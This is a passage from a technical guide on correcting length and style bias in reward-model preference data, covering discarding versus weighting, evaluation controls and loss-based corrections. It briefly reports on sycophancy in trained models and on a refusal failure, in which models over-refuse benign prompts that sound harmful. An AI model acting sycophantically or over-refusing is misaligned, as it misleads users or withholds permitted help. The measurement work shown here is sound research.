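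Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, reproduced the main finding. A language-model judge classified fewer than 1% of the pairs as sycophantic, and more of the flagged responses were rejected than chosen. With a different detector, removing 30,000 pairs reduced sycophancy by a small but statistically significant amount. But the reduction was about what one would expect from simply training less, and the benefits of DPO shrank in the same proportion. Penalising the model during training for relying on an internal representation of sycophancy worked much better.

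Style can spread through a dataset in the same way. If one model writes all the chosen responses, they may be slightly longer and slightly better in almost every pair. A content check would then remove nothing, because each pair contains a real difference in content, and length would still predict the winner. A program can measure length, so balancing or weighting can still adjust for it across the whole dataset. For habits that a program can't measure, drawing responses from a wider range of models is more promising. In OLMo 3, half of the data was built this way, with a language model choosing the winners, and that half produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy.

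## Counting the losses and testing the retrained model

Every way of balancing a dataset leaves the reward model with less to learn from. A test of the retrained model therefore has to separate the benefit of balancing from the harm of losing data.

### What discarding and weighting cost

If the longer response wins a fraction p of the pairs, with p above one half, then discarding pairs it won until longer and shorter responses win equally often keeps a fraction 2(1 − p) of the data.

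If the longer response wins in a fraction p of the n pairs, weighting gives each of those pairs a weight of 0.5/p and each pair won by the shorter response a weight of 0.5/(1 − p). The weights add up to n, and their squares add up to n/(4p(1 − p)). The effective sample size is the square of the first sum divided by the second, or 4p(1 − p)n.

| Longer response wins | Kept after discarding | Effective size with weights |
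|---|---|---|
| 55% | 90% | 99% |
| 63% | 74% | 93% |
| 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 20% | 36% |
| 95% | 10% | 19% |

Weighting gives an effective sample size 2p times that of discarding, where p is the share of pairs in which the longer response wins. But both methods keep the same pairs in which the shorter response wins. With 10,000 pairs and p at 90%, each method keeps 1,000 of these, and weighting only adds 8,000 more pairs in which the longer response wins. If the reward model mainly lacks examples of good short responses, the effective size overstates the advantage of weighting. Discarding also shortens training.

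Weighting can reduce the effective size of a dataset more than discarding does when one group of pairs is extremely lopsided. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of 9,000 pairs and 99% of another 1,000. Discarding within each group keeps 7,220 pairs. Weighting gives a weight of 50 to each of the ten pairs in the small group that the shorter response won, and the effective size of the whole dataset drops to about 2,900. Dropping the small group and weighting the rest gives an effective size of 8,640. The effective size is therefore worth computing for each group as well as for the whole dataset.

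Balancing several features produces many small groups. Suppose a developer records whether the chosen response has more of each of five things: words, bullet points, headers, bold text and paragraph breaks. That makes 2⁵ = 32 cells. Suppose also that one response in each of 1,000 pairs is the more elaborate, that each feature points to it 85% of the time, and that it wins 65% of the time. The expected counts are:

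| Features the chosen response has more of | Cells | Pairs in each |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | 288 |
| Four | 5 | 51 |
| Three | 10 | 10 |
| Two | 10 | 6 |
| One | 5 | 28 |
| None | 1 | 155 |

Twenty of the 32 cells have about ten pairs or fewer. To balance the data exactly, the developer has to match each cell with its mirror image, in which every gap has the opposite sign. Matching a cell of ten pairs with a cell of six mostly removes a difference that arose by chance. A regression avoids this by estimating five coefficients from all 1,000 pairs, but it assumes that the features' effects are additive.

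### Losing variety

The pairs that balancing removes are rarely a random sample. They come mostly from the tasks, sources and prompt types where one side nearly always wins. In this example, the developer balances each prompt type separately:

| Prompt type | Pairs | Longer response wins | Kept after discarding | Effective size with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 5,000 | 62% | 3,800 | 4,710 |
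| Mathematics | 2,000 | 52% | 1,920 | 2,000 |
| Essays and reports | 1,000 | 90% | 200 | 360 |
| Harmful requests | 2,000 | 20% | 800 | 1,280 |

Discarding pairs leaves 67% of the data overall but only 20% of the essays and reports, whose share of the data falls from 10% to 3%. The 100 essay pairs in which the shorter response won may also be unusual, for example because the longer essay was off topic. Weighting preserves each type's share of the total weight, but the essays still carry only as much information as 360 equally weighted pairs.

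Three measures, reported before and after the correction, show most of this damage:

- Prompt coverage is the share of distinct prompts that still have at least one pair. If each prompt has k pairs and each pair survives with probability s, coverage is about 1 − (1 − s)^k. With four pairs per prompt, keeping 74% of the pairs preserves over 99% of the prompts, while keeping 20% preserves 59%. With one pair per prompt, coverage falls as fast as the data.
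- Source shares show how the mix has changed. Half the sum of the absolute changes gives the fraction of the data that has moved between sources or prompt types, which is 15% in the example. One divided by the sum of the squared shares gives the effective number of types, which falls from 2.9 to 2.4.
- Effective size per domain shows where the reward model will have little to learn from, even if the total looks healthy.

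A method can also reduce the weight of a useful source. Under Wang and colleagues' fifteen-loss target, pairs from Magpie Ultra, which supplies 30% of the dataset, systematically lost weight. On average, these pairs lowered the loss on most of the RM-Bench splits, but the method reduced their weight because they lowered it most on the Easy splits.

Evidence that variety itself makes reward models more accurate is mostly indirect. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on about 155,000 human preferences from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They used a separate set of science, mathematics and coding preferences to learn a weight for each Arena pair. The weighted model had a loss of 0.578 on held-out science, mathematics and coding pairs. The best of the methods that kept only the highest-scoring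 pairs had a loss of 0.619. Training on all the pairs equally gave a loss of about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a model that scores every response the same.

This suggests that pairs a filter would throw away can still help at a lower weight. But the methods also used different ways to judge a pair's usefulness, so the result does not isolate the value of keeping every pair. Driss and colleagues also report that weighted mixtures of human and AI labels did better than either source alone. None of their comparisons described here tested variety directly by changing the range of prompts while holding the number of pairs fixed.

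### When lower accuracy is not lower quality

A held-out set drawn from the original data has the same imbalance as the training set. If the longer response is the chosen one in a share q of the test pairs, then

overall accuracy = q × accuracy when the longer response was chosen + (1 − q) × accuracy when the shorter one was

A model that stops relying on length should lose accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is longer and gain it on the others. Zhao and colleagues report both accuracies for an ordinary reward model and for three corrections that don't change the data: a length penalty, which subtracts a multiple of length from the score; the two-output ODIN model; and their own method, bias fitting. The last column averages the two accuracies, which gives the accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each kind of pair.

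| Reward model | Longer chosen | Shorter chosen | Overall | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| Length penalty | 79.8 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 69.4 |
| ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 70.1 | 69.1 |
| Bias fitting | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 80.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 | 64.2 |
| Length penalty | 79.4 | 51.8 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| ODIN | 76.8 | 56.7 | 67.8 | 66.8 |
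| Bias fitting | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 67.7 |

On Qwen, bias fitting has the lowest overall accuracy but the highest accuracy on an equal mix of pairs where the shorter response was chosen and pairs where the longer one was. These differences are small for a test set of about 5,000 pairs, but the shift in accuracy between the two kinds of pair is large. On Gemma, bias fitting's accuracy rises 18.8 points where the shorter response was chosen and falls 11.8 points where the longer one was.

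The formula also shows how large a drop in accuracy the test set's imbalance can explain. If a model loses x points on one kind of pair and gains x on the other, overall accuracy falls by (2q − 1)x. When q is 58% and x is ten, that is only 1.6 points, so the imbalance explains little of the drop that balancing caused on WebGPT.

Pairs of responses with matching styles give a more direct measure of how well the model judges content. RM-Bench's Normal split contains such pairs, and a developer can build a similar set from held-out pairs with nearly equal length and formatting. If accuracy falls on the whole test set but not on these pairs, the model has probably stopped relying on length or style as a shortcut. If accuracy falls on both, the model has lost some ability to judge content.

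The retrained model should be tested on an independent benchmark with its own prompts and responses, because a correction fitted to one benchmark's short answers may not carry over to others.

Blind human judgments are the most expensive check. A useful test uses prompts where the old and new reward models pick different responses from the same 16. Judges see both responses in random order, without knowing which model picked which, and may call them equal. If the new model's picks are shorter and win about half the time, the correction has shortened responses without reducing quality. With 400 judgments, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

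AI judges are cheaper, but many share the bias under test. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues described earlier, chatbots rewarded only for length won 59% of simulated comparisons with their starting models on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Chatbots trained with learned reward models won 58% and 63%. A rising win rate from such a judge is therefore weak evidence that the reward model learned to recognise quality.

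### Controls

A balanced subset differs from the original data in three ways: it has fewer pairs, a different mix of sources and no length imbalance. Four training runs can separate these effects:

| Training data | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|
| All pairs | – |
| Random subset, same size as the balanced one | Fewer pairs |
| Random subset, same size and same source mix | Changed mix |
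| Balanced subset | No length imbalance |

All four runs should have the same number of training steps, or the models trained on the smaller sets will also get less training. If the developer usually makes one pass through the data, results from one-pass runs are worth reporting too.

Random subsets often perform about as well as the full data. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, a chatbot trained by DPO on all the pairs won 15.2% of comparisons with GPT-4, one trained on a random 30% won 14.7%, and one trained on a selected 30% won 21.0%. In a test for a shopping application, a random 40% scored 1.37 and the full data scored 1.33. If a balanced subset matches the full data, a developer therefore learns little about the effect of balancing unless a random subset of the same size does worse.

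The effect of filtering can differ between datasets. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which describes a small AI judge, compared subsets picked by a reward model with random subsets of equal size, such as 20,000 pairs each. Filtering greatly improved some datasets and made less difference to others, so the developers used the comparison to decide which ones to filter.

Random subsets also show whether a selection method has changed the length balance. A method that picks pairs for their estimated usefulness could favour pairs in which the shorter response won, and so replace an imbalance towards long responses with one towards short ones. Comparing length agreement in the selected pairs with that in a random subset of the same size would reveal this.

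For weighting, the equivalent control shuffles the weights at random among the pairs, preferably within each source. The shuffled weights have the same spread and effective size but are unrelated to length. If training with them lowers accuracy just as much, the cause is uneven weighting rather than the correction. This control could also test whether reversed labels caused the drop in the RewardBench 2 score with patterning's fifteen-loss target, because shuffling its weights would reverse the same number of labels at random. A similar drop would point to general damage from reversing labels, though random reversals may do more harm than chosen ones.

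Corrected models can vary more between runs than ordinary ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of Hard accuracy across five seeds was 1.2 points with the original data and 2.5 with the main target. The difference between one run of each would therefore have a margin of error of about five points. Averaging five runs of each reduces the margin to about 2.4 points (a standard error of 1.2). Using the same seeds for both versions also removes some of the chance variation.

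Finally, the developer needs test data that was not used to choose the correction. Driss and colleagues use one set of preferences to learn the weights, another 100 examples to decide when to stop training, and a third set for the final test. A developer should also choose bin widths, caps and targets without using the final test data. If a developer tries ten caps on the test data and reports the best Hard accuracy, that figure will overstate accuracy on new prompts.

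### Signs of residual bias and overcorrection

Residual bias and overcorrection show up in the same tests, with opposite results:

| Test | Residual bias | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Easy accuracy far above Hard | Hard accuracy above Easy |
| Held-out pairs with reliable labels | More accurate when the longer response is better | More accurate when the shorter response is better |
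| Adding restatements to an answer | Score rises | Score falls steeply |
| Deleting a necessary step | Score falls too little | Score rises |
| Picking the best of 16 answers | Picks padded answers | Picks answers that omit what the user asked for |

A small drop in score after padding is not a concern, since people also tend to dislike padding slightly. Deleting a necessary step is a better test of overcorrection because a good reward model should give the response a lower score for the missing content, regardless of length.

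These tests need separate results for each subject. With patterning's main target, Easy accuracy was still 17 points above Hard accuracy overall, which looks like residual bias. On benign prompts that sound harmful, Hard accuracy was 37 points above Easy, which is the refusal failure described earlier. A stronger correction would have reduced the overall gap but probably made the refusal failure worse.

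Testing the model on prompts that call for different styles also helps. *RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark for chat, writing, reasoning and safety in which each item has four responses in different styles. Each response is the right choice for three differently worded prompts, so a reward model that always prefers the same response can be right on only three of the 12 prompts. A developer could use such items to check that a correction for length has not taught the model to prefer plain answers everywhere.

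### Modelling length in the loss

Changing the loss keeps every pair at full weight. Zhao and colleagues' bias fitting first trains an ordinary reward model. It then trains a small network that sees only a response's length and learns to predict the reward. In the final stage, the two models take turns to train, eight steps at a time. The reward model's loss is

−log σ(d) + |correlation between the reward and the length network's prediction|

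where d is the chosen score minus the rejected score. The second term is zero when the reward no longer follows the fitted length curve, which need not be a straight line.

They trained the reward models on 30,000 pairs of Anthropic's dialogues and used each one in two ways. In best-of-8 sampling, the reward model picked one of eight responses. For DPO, it relabelled another 8,000 pairs, and they then trained a chatbot on those pairs. The table gives win rates against the starting chatbot, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for length, followed by the average answer length in tokens.

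| Reward model | Qwen, best of 8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, best of 8 | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% / 148 | 58.6% / 254 | 62.9% / 179 | 57.4% / 267 |
| Length penalty | 69.2% / 144 | 57.7% / 227 | 62.7% / 158 | 57.8% / 250 |
| ODIN | 71.4% / 115 | 58.9% / 244 | 63.5% / 168 | 58.0% / 214 |
| Bias fitting | 72.6% / 125 | 62.2% / 174 | 66.7% / 123 | 59.5% / 189 |

Bias fitting has the highest win rate in every column and shortens answers by 16–32% compared with the ordinary reward model. The Qwen chatbot trained by DPO also improved from 4.44 to 4.82 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and from 17.4% to 19.0% on a test of following instructions. This is good evidence that the correction did not reduce quality. However, none of the four reward models was trained on balanced data, so the experiment cannot show whether bias fitting beats discarding or weighting data.

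Bias fitting has the same weakness as full balancing when longer responses are better on average. The penalty pushes the overall correlation between reward and length towards zero, whatever caused it, and reaching zero requires the model to score responses lower for being long.

A developer who has measured the annotators' bias can put that number in the loss instead. Let B be their preference, in log-odds, for the longer of two equally good responses. The loss becomes −log σ(d + B) when the longer response was chosen and −log σ(d − B) when the shorter one was. The reward model then only has to fit the part of each label that the bias doesn't account for. With B = 1, a longer response that wins 73% of the time gets the same score as its rival, because the bias alone would produce that win rate. This correction follows from the Bradley–Terry formula if the bias shifts the log-odds toward the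 longer response by the same amount in every pair, but it needs experimental confirmation.

The developer has to leave out the length term when using the scores. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* subtracts a multiple of the length gap from d both during training and afterwards. A flexible reward model could cancel the term by scoring long responses higher, so the term's benefit may depend on limited training. In the paper's tests, performance fell both without the term and with a very large multiple.

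### Choosing a correction

The choice depends on how lopsided the data are, how many pairs the developer can spare, and whether length is a legitimate reason to prefer a response. The cut-offs below are rules of thumb, not experimental results.

1. Train a reward model on the unmodified data and run the tests for residual bias. If it does not reward padding, leave the data alone, even if the longer response wins 60% of the pairs. Leave them alone too if the model already favours short responses, since discarding longer wins would make this worse.

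2. Find out why longer responses win, using matched-content comparisons within each prompt type. Where annotators show no preference for padding and the longer answers really are better, keep the labels and weights as they are. Where users ask for a particular length, exclude those prompts from the correction. If the trained model still rewards padding there, adding carefully checked ties is safer than balancing.

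3. Train on a random half and a random quarter of the data. If the half does as well as the whole, the developer can afford to discard half. If accuracy falls noticeably, every pair matters and weighting is the better choice.

4. For the prompt types that still need correcting, choose by how often the more successful side wins:

| Winning side's share | Pairs to spare | Few pairs to spare |
|---|---|---|
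| Up to 55% | Leave alone, or check for opposite imbalances in subgroups | Leave alone |
| 55–75% | Discard within length bins | Weight |
| 75–90% | Discard, then check prompt coverage | Weight, with a cap |
| Over 90% | Discard only if hundreds of the rarer wins remain | Model length in the loss, or collect more pairs |

5. Start with a partial correction and retrain with the controls. Increase its strength only while the bias is falling and accuracy on style-matched pairs is steady. If Hard accuracy rises above Easy in any subject, reduce the correction there.

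The table alone can be misleading. WebGPT's imbalance was slight, but after balancing, the reward model did little better than guessing. When that happens, the labels contain too little usable information about quality, and money is better spent relabelling some of the pairs than trying another way of weighting them.
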